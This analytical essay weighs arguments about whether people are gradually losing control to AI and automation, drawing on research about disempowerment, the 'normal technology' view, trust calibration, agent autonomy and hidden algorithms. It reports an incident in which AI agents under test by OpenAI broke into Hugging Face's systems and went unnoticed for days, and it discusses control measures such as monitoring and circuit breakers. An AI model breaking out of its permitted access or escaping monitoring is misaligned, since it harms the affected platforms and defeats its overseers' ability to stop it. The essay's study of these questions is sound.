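Their advice also illustrates the pressure they describe. They warn that governments will be forced to rely on automated defence, but they still think states need to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command. They consider a voluntary halt implausible because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

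### Objections and replies

One objection is that machines have taken over human tasks for centuries and people have mostly become better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to work that still needed them. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. If AI can do that part too, past automation is weak evidence that people will benefit again. But this reply depends on a forecast that AI will be able to do nearly all human work. If people keep even a modest set of jobs that machines can't do well, they also keep some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

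The state can regulate companies, and the public can restrain the state. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these same connections can also spread the damage, because a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and culture, but governments eventually did restrict smoking. Checks and balances can therefore work even when they are slow, provided the delay doesn't make the harm permanent.

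The most detailed recent criticism concerns people's resistance to new technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise more effectively than their predecessors because many are highly skilled professionals.

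Jedlička argues that people's beliefs about AI matter as much as what AI does. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists. On this view, what people notice about AI also affects the outcome.

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues suggested that a state with advanced AI could predict a revolt and shut it down, and that it would need fewer human soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Jedlička fairly objects that they treat conflict only in passing, but he goes too far in claiming that they leave out all restraining feedback. They discuss votes, strikes and boycotts, and argue that these will weaken as human work loses its value. Christiano also expects the public to push for reform, though he thinks most of these efforts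 would be badly directed.

History doesn't prove Jedlička right either. The machine-breakers noticed what was happening and organised against it, but the power looms stayed. Jedlička says that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His examples are good evidence that people will notice and resist when machines threaten their living, but weaker evidence that resistance restores control. They provide little evidence about delegating tasks to machines when this threatens nobody's living, as with automatic updates or alert sorting.

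Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so he expects AI to spread along different paths and at different speeds. Christiano wrote in 2019 that states which "put on the brakes" would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Neither gives data on how far behind they would fall. If a region that slowed down fell only slightly behind, it could keep people in charge of important services and preserve the skills and procedures that, according to the third step of the argument, everyone would lose.

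## The argument that people delegate by choice and keep control

Jedlička expects people to resist automation that threatens them. Another reply to the gradual scenarios is that people don't need to resist most delegation, because whoever delegates stays in charge. On this view, a web-shop administrator who never thinks about her backups is getting what she wanted from them.

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead used mathematical notation to explain why inattention can be a benefit. Someone who knows algebra can rearrange an equation by following rules for moving symbols, without working out again what each step means, which leaves attention for the hard part of the problem. Whitehead concluded that civilisation advances as people increase the number of important things they can do without thinking about them. He compared thinking to a cavalry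 charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

If Whitehead was right, people who ignore an automated function aren't necessarily making a mistake. For example, an automatic backup would save little work if someone had to watch it every night.

People can also give up the work without giving up control. A restaurant owner who never cooks can still set the menu, taste the food and dismiss the cook. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The owner can do all three with her kitchen. On this view, who could do the work by hand is the least important of the five questions about control, because an owner who can't cook can hire another cook.

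### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control even if AI becomes far more advanced than it is today, with a growing share of human work devoted to controlling it.

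They reject two extreme ways of keeping control. One is to rely on an AI system's training to make it behave safely. The other is to have a person approve every action, which they expect to end with the person rubber-stamping or with a less careful competitor winning the business. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to wear down human checks. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop approving individual actions and still keep control by other means, many of them borrowed from safety engineering and computer security:

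- audits, which test a system before launch and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring, which calls in a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour;
- circuit breakers, which halt the system when it crosses a set limit;
- least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its task requires;
- reversible actions, which people can undo.

The administrator could let her AI agent restart servers but not delete customer records. She could also have it stopped automatically if it spends too much, and keep a copy of every setting it changes. She could then ignore most of what it did and still limit the damage from a mistake. The software engineer Karthik Vaidhyanathan calls such restrictions "bounded autonomy" in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*.

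Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Electric generators brought factories little benefit for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around production lines. In August 2024, before most of today's AI agents existed, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

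They see less danger in competition than Kulveit and colleagues do, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did best among the companies developing self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise and Uber are like a firm in the example of the two rivals for which dropping the checks costs more than it saves.

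But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also gives a counterexample. Social media companies competed to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain them. Researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds caused, whereas investigators can usually trace a car crash to a product and its maker. Competition therefore discourages careless delegation mainly where someone can trace a failure to the firm responsible, and the harms of much routine automation are hard to trace, like those of feeds. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to cover such cases. Their analysis excludes military AI, where *Superintelligence Strategy* expects some of the strongest pressure to automate.

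### How its authors revised the view

In September 2025, a guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, separated the argument that AI will spread slowly from the argument about safety, so that readers could accept one without the other. It said that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, called the idea that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

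Kapoor and Narayanan have since narrowed their claims. In May 2026, they stressed in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. They made a larger revision after a breach in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

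In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), AI as Normal Technology admits that it was "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were still developing and testing a system. It now says that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control methods will keep up with the agents' abilities only if companies and governments invest in them.

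They still hold much of the original view. They say known methods would have prevented the July breach, and that people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They take this as evidence that problems with AI will grow gradually and give people warning. It is reasonable evidence, but it comes only from failures that people detected.

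The admission about precautions is more damaging. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, but one of the companies with the most expertise then failed to use existing methods. Kulveit and colleagues argued that firms would stop paying for control, not that control would be technically impossible.

### When relying on a machine is correct

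Whether someone delegates too much depends partly on how good the machine is. In the standard account, *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that follows, and it is appropriate when trust matches what the automation can do, which they call calibration. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it will fail, and too little leads them to reject one that would help.

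Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. The same standard applies to checking. Suppose checking the previous night's backup takes five minutes, and an unnoticed failure causes ten hours of extra work. If backups fail one night in a thousand, skipping the check adds an average of 0.6 minutes of work a night. If they fail one night in twenty, it adds 30 minutes. A nightly check is worthwhile only in the second case, but an administrator who skips it looks equally inattentive in both.

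There is more reason to check a system if a fault persists until someone looks. A broken backup may keep failing every night, so even a very reliable one is worth testing occasionally. The administrator also has to know the failure rate, which can change after an update.

Lee and See add two requirements beyond the overall level of trust. Trust should track differences in capability, so that a large improvement or decline in the machine noticeably changes how much people trust it. Trust should also be specific to the task and the conditions. A person may be right to trust an agent to restart a server but not to trust it with a database, or to trust it on a normal day but not during an outage.

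AI agents make this harder because an average score can hide erratic behaviour. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, since reliability has lagged behind. An agent that always fails on the same kind of task is easier to supervise than one that fails equally often but unpredictably, because its user can learn which tasks not to delegate.

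### How much people hand over to agents

The companies that build AI agents seem to restrict them heavily. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, 60 included how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. In 68% of those 60 systems, the agent took at most about ten steps, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably more steps, so builders apparently tighten the limits for real users.

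In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent checked a patient's insurance coverage, then whether the treatment was medically necessary, then the risks, and could not change that order. Another diagnosed faults in live systems and wrote bug reports for engineers but could not alter anything. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

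The builders' main reason for limiting agents was unreliability. Asked for their top development priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, and 3% chose governance. If most builders limit agents because the agents make mistakes, they may relax the limits as the agents improve. Lee and See would call that appropriate, while Kulveit and colleagues would see another small step in the gradual loss of human control that they fear. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, but a survey from a single period can't test that prediction.

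Their sample also leans towards people in their professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Their interviewees named models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Counting steps also doesn't show whether the person who intervenes examines the work or just clicks through.

In a smaller study, *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people organised a seminar series on two consecutive days with an agent that planned the schedule and wrote emails to simulated speakers. Participants could read and edit the agent's rules, and it stopped to ask them about requests that the rules didn't cover. Between the first and second day, their average rating of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. One participant said they would intervene more at first,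 then let the agent act more autonomously if it proved consistent.

Participants still distinguished between tasks. Their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, while their comfort with letting it send them unreviewed rose only from about 3 to about 4.3. It barely changed for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something, because these depended on judgements that participants found hard to write down as rules. Two organisers then used the system for three real events, and both kept the right to approve every action.

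This pattern fits appropriate reliance well. People delegated more as the system became predictable, and held back where an error would embarrass them in front of a real person. But Long and colleagues recorded attitudes, so their results don't show whether trust grew faster than the agent's performance warranted. The participants were also daily users of AI, aged 21 to 30.

One participant relied on the agent to flag unusual cases and had begun to skim everything else. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the flagging component was right 93% of the time. Someone who reads only the flagged messages won't see the unusual ones it misses. But the flags also caught a mistake by another participant, who had skimmed a reply and wrongly thought everything was settled.

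### People who delegate too little

Evidence that people sometimes refuse good help counts against the fear that they hand over control too readily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Some first saw a statistical model make forecasts, including its errors, and others did not. Everyone then chose whether to tie their earnings to the model's forecasts or a human's.

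The model was more accurate than the humans, but people who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

People aren't always averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail, which may explain part of the difference. If so, aversion limits delegation mainly when people can see the errors. An administrator may stop using an agent after one botched repair but keep an alert sorter that has been filtering out important warnings unnoticed for months.

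In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Letting them make small adjustments was enough, and allowing larger ones made little further difference. This suggests that people want to keep some control when they delegate, but also that very little control may satisfy them.

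### Whether the owner could really stop it

The restaurant owner's control depends on her being able to dismiss the cook. If he is the only cook in town, she still has the authority to dismiss him but will have no food to serve the next day. NDTV Profit's *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* also distinguishes the authority to intervene from the ability to use it. The web-shop administrator can turn off automatic scaling and rent servers by hand, but if she turns off the payment software, the shop stops earning. A better test of her control is whether she could switch a system off tomorrow and carry on with consequences she would accept.

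People who hold this view can reply that depending on a system doesn't mean losing control of it. Few cities could function for long without electricity, but governments still regulate the companies that supply it. An owner can also constrain a system without stopping it, by narrowing its permissions or reversing its last change. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend backup components for critical functions and oppose concentrating power in a few systems. Many people in IT also want to keep their own access to live systems, and experienced users interrupt AI agents more often than beginners do.

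This is a good answer for a shop that can change suppliers, but it is weaker when every supplier has automated the same function and nobody remembers how to do it any other way. It also moves control from the owner to a regulator, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will stay responsive once they no longer depend on human work.

### Whether the owner knows what she has delegated

An owner who doesn't know a system is running can't inspect it or decide to stop it. Pan and colleagues got their answers from people who build agents and know where the limits are, but the employees and customers who use those agents may not know. The participants in *DoubleAgents* could see the rules, the schedule and the full email history on one screen, whereas the administrator's automatic updates may have been on by default.

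No one can know every detail of what they depend on, and defenders of delegation don't expect them to. Airline passengers, for example, rely on inspectors they will never meet. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to make agents' activity visible to people, and they list labelling and certification among the ways to help buyers who can't judge safety themselves. These measures let an owner delegate the inspection too, as long as someone does it.

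In July, OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents and more expertise than almost any other operator. The Hindustan Times reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. For at least six days, OpenAI couldn't use its authority because it didn't know there was anything to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that better precautions were available. But OpenAI at least knew it was running agents, while many people don't know that systems they rely on are automated.

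## The argument that automation is hidden from the people who rely on it

Another explanation is that design and organisation hide automation from the people who rely on it. This differs from the explanations that people lose control in small steps, each of which they could in principle have seen, or that they delegate knowingly. Designers build systems so that users won't have to think about them, and companies divide work so that the person who relies on a function is seldom the person who set it up. On this view, telling people to pay more attention does little good, because nothing on their screens shows them what to look for.

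### Technology that disappears into use

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wanted computers to be designed so that people would stop noticing them. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," wrote Weiser (1991) in *The Computer for the 21st Century*. His model was writing, since a literate person can take in a street sign without consciously reading it and keep thinking about the journey. Weiser attributed this to human psychology rather than technology, because people stop being aware of what they have learned well. Whitehead had made much the same point about algebra.

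Weiser's other main example is a typical car, whose shop manual listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that move small parts). They started the engine, cleaned the windscreen and locked the doors. Weiser thought a driver who paid careful attention might be able to tell when a motor was running, but saw no point in doing so.

Weiser treated the motors in a car and a familiar street sign as examples of the same kind of invisibility. He wanted hundreds of computers in every room, most of them invisible "in fact as well as in metaphor". But the two examples differ in how much control they leave people. Practice makes people overlook a street sign, though anyone who can read can still go back and spell it out. A driver may never have known about the motors, because engineers put them behind panels. She would need the manual to learn about them, and she may not know there is anything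 to look up.

Weiser's laboratory built an early version of such an office, and the experience gave him doubts. Staff wore badges that transmitted their identity to receivers around the building, so doors opened for the right people and telephone calls followed staff from room to room. In *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s*, Weiser, Gold and Brown (1999) recalled that newspapers saw a threat to privacy, while they themselves thought the real problem was control. When a system is both invisible and extensive, they wrote, "it becomes hard to know what is controlling what", and also hard to tell a broken part from one that is working correctly but isn't helping.

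They still hoped that people would use computers with as little thought as a carpenter gives a well-balanced hammer, though they admitted that nobody had worked out how to combine simplicity with control. That is harder than the comparison suggests. A carpenter can forget about his hammer and still be the one who acts, because it moves only when he swings it, whereas an automatic door opens without anyone operating it.

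Hidden automation may be harmless if people can inspect it when they want to. In *Privacy Mirrors*, Nguyen and Mynatt argued that the danger of invisible computing comes from interfaces that don't give people the tools to understand a system and shape its behaviour. The web-shop administrator's automatic updates have a log and an off switch, which meet that standard as long as she knows they exist.

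### What a breakdown reveals

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) is the best-known account of how people discover the systems their work depends on. Star and Ruhleder studied the introduction of the Worm Community System, software meant to help about 1,400 biologists share research on a tiny worm. Over three years, they interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists in 25 laboratories.

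Star and Ruhleder listed eight properties of infrastructure. One is transparency, which means that people can use infrastructure without reassembling it for each task. Another is that it "becomes visible upon breakdown". People notice the server when it goes down, the bridge when it washes out and the power supply when the lights fail. Star and Ruhleder added that backup equipment makes the failed system even more noticeable.

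Star and Ruhleder thought a system becomes infrastructure only in relation to somebody's work, and they rejected the common image of infrastructure as something that by nature sinks into the background. The water supply is part of making dinner for a cook, something to repair for a plumber, and a variable in a complex equation for a city planner. New Alphabet School's *scaffolding hard and soft critical and generative infrastructures* quotes a passage in which Star and Geoffrey Bowker made the same point, that the rails are infrastructure for a railroad engineer only when she is a passenger.

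Automation is always hidden from particular people, depending on which part of a system they work on. An administrator who configures and repairs a shop's web server knows how that server works, but she relies on the cloud platform underneath it without seeing how it runs. Engineers at the cloud company may know as little about the shop's server as she knows about their platform.

Organisations also hide automation by leaving knowledge of it to a few people. Most of the laboratories in the worm study had one "computer person", often a student, who ordered new programs and designed the databases, so everyone else could use a database without learning how it worked. Star and Ruhleder also observed that newcomers have to learn about infrastructure deliberately, while established members take it for granted. A new employee who asks why a script runs every night may therefore understand it better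 than colleagues who have depended on it for years.

Designers have their own reasons for hiding how a system works. Star (1996) described a tension in participatory design, in which future users help to shape a system. Good infrastructure works without its users noticing it, but they can only help to improve it if the designers show them its problems.

Breakdowns also don't reliably reveal automation to the people who depend on it. People notice failures that stop something they want, such as a payment page that won't load. If the administrator's alert sorter wrongly holds back one warning in a hundred, nothing visibly stops, and her screen doesn't show that a warning is missing. An automatic backup that takes over within seconds can hide a failure from everyone who doesn't read its log. When people do learn about a system from its failure, they learn about it when they are least able to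 study it.

### Facebook users who didn't know about the filter

Facebook's News Feed shows how long such a system can go unnoticed. An algorithm selects which of their friends' posts users see there. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users from the area around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used Facebook at least once a day. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their feed.

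Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that an algorithm was choosing which stories to show them. They believed every story from their friends appeared. When they missed one, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything the person's friends had posted and one with only what Facebook had displayed. Eleven of the 25 discovered that they had misjudged people. Seven had thought that certain friends didn't post, and a few that friends had left Facebook. The participant whose words became the paper's title had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't close. No visible failure had corrected these beliefs, because a feed with posts missing looks the same as a feed from friends who rarely post.

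Users may have missed the filter because they weren't paying attention or because Facebook's design hid it. Eslami and colleagues compared the people who knew about the filter with those who didn't. The two groups did not differ noticeably in how many years they had used Facebook, how many friends they had, or what share of their friends' stories the algorithm hid. But those who knew visited the site about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group also knew. They had come to suspect a filter because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches.

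The page managers' experience supports the idea that design keeps people unaware, since they saw the numbers and understood what was happening. Other results count against it, because attention and a little inference were enough to find the filter. Twelve of the 15 aware participants had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, which anyone could have seen on the ordinary screen. Seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much material to fit it all in.

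Giving people settings to adjust their feed was not enough to make them aware of the filter. Of the 25 unaware participants, 19 had used at least one such setting, for instance to hide a story or unfollow a friend, without realising that Facebook was also choosing what they saw. The other six were the only participants who had never used one. It is also unclear whether using Facebook more makes people aware of the filter, because people who learn about it may then start to visit more often and experiment with it.

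Eslami and colleagues wrote to the participants two to six months later, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had begun to influence what they saw by changing settings or choosing more carefully which posts to like. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

This result partly supports the view that people delegate to automated systems knowingly. Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter, and when the researchers let them rearrange a sample of shown and hidden stories, they moved only 17% of the stories on average. They were less happy with how often it showed them particular friends, and moved 43% of their friends between the categories of rarely, sometimes and mostly shown. Most of them would probably have agreed to some filter if Facebook had asked. But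 25 of them could neither agree nor refuse, because they didn't know about the filter until the researchers told them.

The interviews took place between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space. Social media users have heard a great deal about algorithms since then, and the 62.5% figure describes a small, local group at that time. The study is still valuable because the researchers compared what people believed about a specific decision with what the machine had done.

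### How many people recognise AI

Larger and newer surveys mostly ask about AI in general. The polling company Gallup, with the organisation Telescope, surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. The study defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" (Maese, 2025, *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*). When asked whether they had used a product with AI in the past seven days, 36% of respondents said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure.

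The survey also asked about six kinds of product that commonly contain AI. In the same week, 87% had used a weather app or website, 83% a streaming service, 82% online shopping, 81% social media, 81% navigation and 50% a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. 99% had used at least one of the six, and 83% at least four. Of the people who had said no to the general question, half had used five or six and another 37% three or four.

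Gallup summarised its survey results by saying that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI. That figure combines people who said no with people who were unsure, although someone who is unsure hasn't denied using AI. Using a product also isn't the same as using the AI in it. A person can open a streaming service to watch a film she has already chosen and ignore every recommendation.

Among people who said they had used no AI product, 35% had used a voice assistant that week, or 17% to 18% of all adults. They can hardly have thought a human was answering them. Some may have forgotten using one, but many must have known they were talking to a machine and not counted it as AI.

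The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested recognition with multiple-choice questions instead. For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), it surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Each of the six questions offered four answers, one of which used AI, and a "not sure" option. In the question on health products, for example, the wrong answers were thermometers, home COVID-19 tests and pulse oximeters.

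| Use of AI | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Customised playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email services that sort out spam | 51% |

On average, people got 3.7 of the six right. Thirty per cent got all six, and 31% got two or fewer. Education made a large difference. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six, compared with 14% of those who had gone no further than high school.

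These scores probably overstate knowledge, since a blind guess among four answers is right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know about spam filters had guessed, a score of 51% would mean that only about 35% knew the answer. Many people presumably chose "not sure" instead, so the true share is between 35% and 51%. Spam filtering came last in the table, and like the News Feed it works by keeping things from people. It is also among the oldest and most familiar examples, and people may think of it as part of email rather than as AI.

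More Americans now say they interact with AI frequently. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 36% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in December 2022. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 48% between 2022 and 2026. People may be using more AI or recognising more of what they already used, and the question about interaction can't separate the two.

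When asked in the same survey which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines. Yet six in ten say they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

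Surveys of AI use depend on respondents recognizing AI when they use it. Pew asked people whether they had a thermostat, doorbell or robot vacuum, and then whether it had AI features, so its count leaves out owners who don't know about the features. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports a June 2025 survey and warns that its figures reflect respondents' own ideas of what AI is and that some may not know they are using it.

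People's confidence is a poor guide to what they know. In the Rutgers University survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but they scored 49%. If respondents had to choose between two answers each time, guessing at random would have scored about as well. If they could also answer "don't know", the same score could reflect more real knowledge.

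Either way, daily users were much more confident than other respondents but scored almost the same. This resembles the Facebook result, in which people learned little about the filter from years of exposure. But the Rutgers sample came from an online panel whose members were not randomly selected, and understanding how AI works is different from knowing where it operates.

### Knowing the label, the decision and the dependence

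The strongest objection to Gallup's conclusion is that people who don't call a weather app "AI" may still know that a computer makes the forecast. This objection applies to most of the survey evidence, which tests whether people use the term "AI" for the same products as researchers do. The term's meaning has also been changing, and many people now associate it first with chatbots.

A person can fail to know three separate things:

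- **The label.** She knows that a computer makes the forecast but doesn't call it AI.
- **The decision.** She believes that a person made a choice, or that nobody did, when a machine made it. Facebook users who thought they saw every post were in this position.
- **The dependence.** She knows that a machine decides but not how much else relies on it, or what would happen if it stopped.

| Study | The label | The decision | The dependence |
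|---|---|---|---|
| Maese | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Measured | Only indirectly | Not measured |
| Eslami and colleagues | Not measured | Measured | Partly, through mistaken beliefs about friends |
| Rutgers University | Only general knowledge of AI | Not measured | Not measured |

Not knowing that a system is called AI does the least harm to a person's control over it. The administrator can supervise her scaling rule equally well whether she calls it AI, a script or a setting. The label can matter when a law or company policy applies only to AI, or when someone who worries about AI wants to avoid using it.

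Not knowing about an automated decision is more serious, because it keeps people from checking or challenging it. Most people seem to want to be told when AI is used to make decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 77% wanted the same from schools that evaluate students, and fewer than 6% disagreed with either requirement. It is therefore hard to argue that people are content not to know about such decisions, though these results don't show whether they would read a notice on a weather app.

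Not knowing how much depends on an automated system matters most for infrastructure, and it can affect experts. Suppose the administrator knows that software renews the shop's certificates but has forgotten that her monitoring service reaches her through an encrypted connection that uses one of them. A failed renewal could then take down the shop and block the warning. She knows the label and the decision, but she is wrong about how much depends on the renewals.

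None of these surveys asked people to trace such a connection. Their large samples are good evidence that many Americans don't recognise everyday products as AI, but that is the least important of the three gaps. The evidence that people miss a machine's decisions comes mainly from 40 Facebook users in 2013. It is stronger than the small sample suggests because the researchers could show each participant exactly what the machine had withheld. However, it can't be used to estimate how many people are unaware of such decisions today, or to determine whether people who run systems are also unaware of them.

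### Four factual points in dispute

Each of the three explanations of gradual automation can be true of a different system. A firm may knowingly delegate its backups, lose the ability to set prices by hand because of competition, and not know that a supplier's software ranks its job applicants. The explanations lead to different expectations on four points of fact.

| Point in dispute | If control slips away in small steps | If people delegate knowingly | If automation is hidden |
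|---|---|---|---|
| Can people tell who is in control? | Less and less, as systems grow more complex | Yes, for the functions that matter to them | Often not, because the system doesn't show them |
| Does slow change escape them? | Often, though competition may carry them along even if they notice | They miss details but notice changes that affect their goals | Yes, and a sudden change can escape them too if nothing displays it |
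| Does checking decline? | Yes, below what is safe, because checks cost time and money | Yes, but roughly in line with how reliable the machine is | It may never start, because people can't check what they don't know about |
| Can they take control back? | Eventually not, once skills and alternatives have gone | Yes, through limits, reversals and other suppliers | Yes, if they find out in time and the design gives them a way in |

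Opinion polls can't settle these points, because a person who is mistaken about a system will give a mistaken answer. To test whether people can tell who is in control, researchers need a record of who acted. To test whether checking has declined too far, they need to know how often the machine is wrong. To test whether someone could take the work back, they need to know how well she did the last time she tried.

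## How people judge whether they or a machine is in control

People judge who is in control by what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. This feeling comes from cues: whether they pressed the button, whether the result matched their intention, and whether they could have stopped it. These cues work well for a kettle or a bicycle, but any of them can mislead people about an automated system.

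### Pressing the button

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) measured how people's sense of agency changes as a machine takes over a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular flying expertise, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the computer always raised the alarm. The participant or the computer then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect.

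In the least automated setting, the participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button. In the next, the computer chose the heading, and in the third it also entered the heading. In the most automated setting, the computer pressed the button too, and the participant only watched. After nine trials in each setting, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every increase in automation, and the level of automation accounted for 79% of the variation within participants' ratings.

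Participants pressed the same button in three of the four settings, but felt less responsible for the result when the computer had chosen the heading. So people judge their control by more than whether they pressed the button. Similarly, when the web-shop administrator approves a repair that her AI agent has proposed, she may not feel that she decided on it, even though she completes the action.

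Berberian and colleagues also used an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement. *Beyond the “urge to move”* describes the usual version of the test, in which people watch a clock and report when they pressed a key or heard a tone. If the tone follows the key press, they report the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each happens alone.

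Participants in the flight experiment estimated, without a clock, the time between the button press and a message that said whether the conflict was resolved. The true gap was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, though participants believed it could be anything up to three. To give an example with invented figures, a 1.5-second gap might feel like 1.2 seconds to someone who chose the heading and 1.6 to someone who only watched. The estimates lengthened with each increase in automation, although automation made no clear difference to estimates of the 0.75-second gap. Longer estimates went with lower ratings (the average correlation was −0.84), but each participant's correlation was calculated from only four points.

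Psychologists disagree about whether these time judgements measure agency. As evidence that they do, *Beyond the “urge to move”* cites experiments in which binding disappeared when a magnetic pulse to the brain, rather than the person's intention, caused the movement. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* says that such experiments had methodological faults, and that newer ones found comparable binding without any intended action. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research that attributes binding to causation, meaning that any cause and its effect seem closer together in time. Predictability and attention may also contribute. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* describes the findings for adults as mixed, and reports an experiment with children aged 4 to 11 in which binding was about as strong when a machine started the event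 as when the child did.

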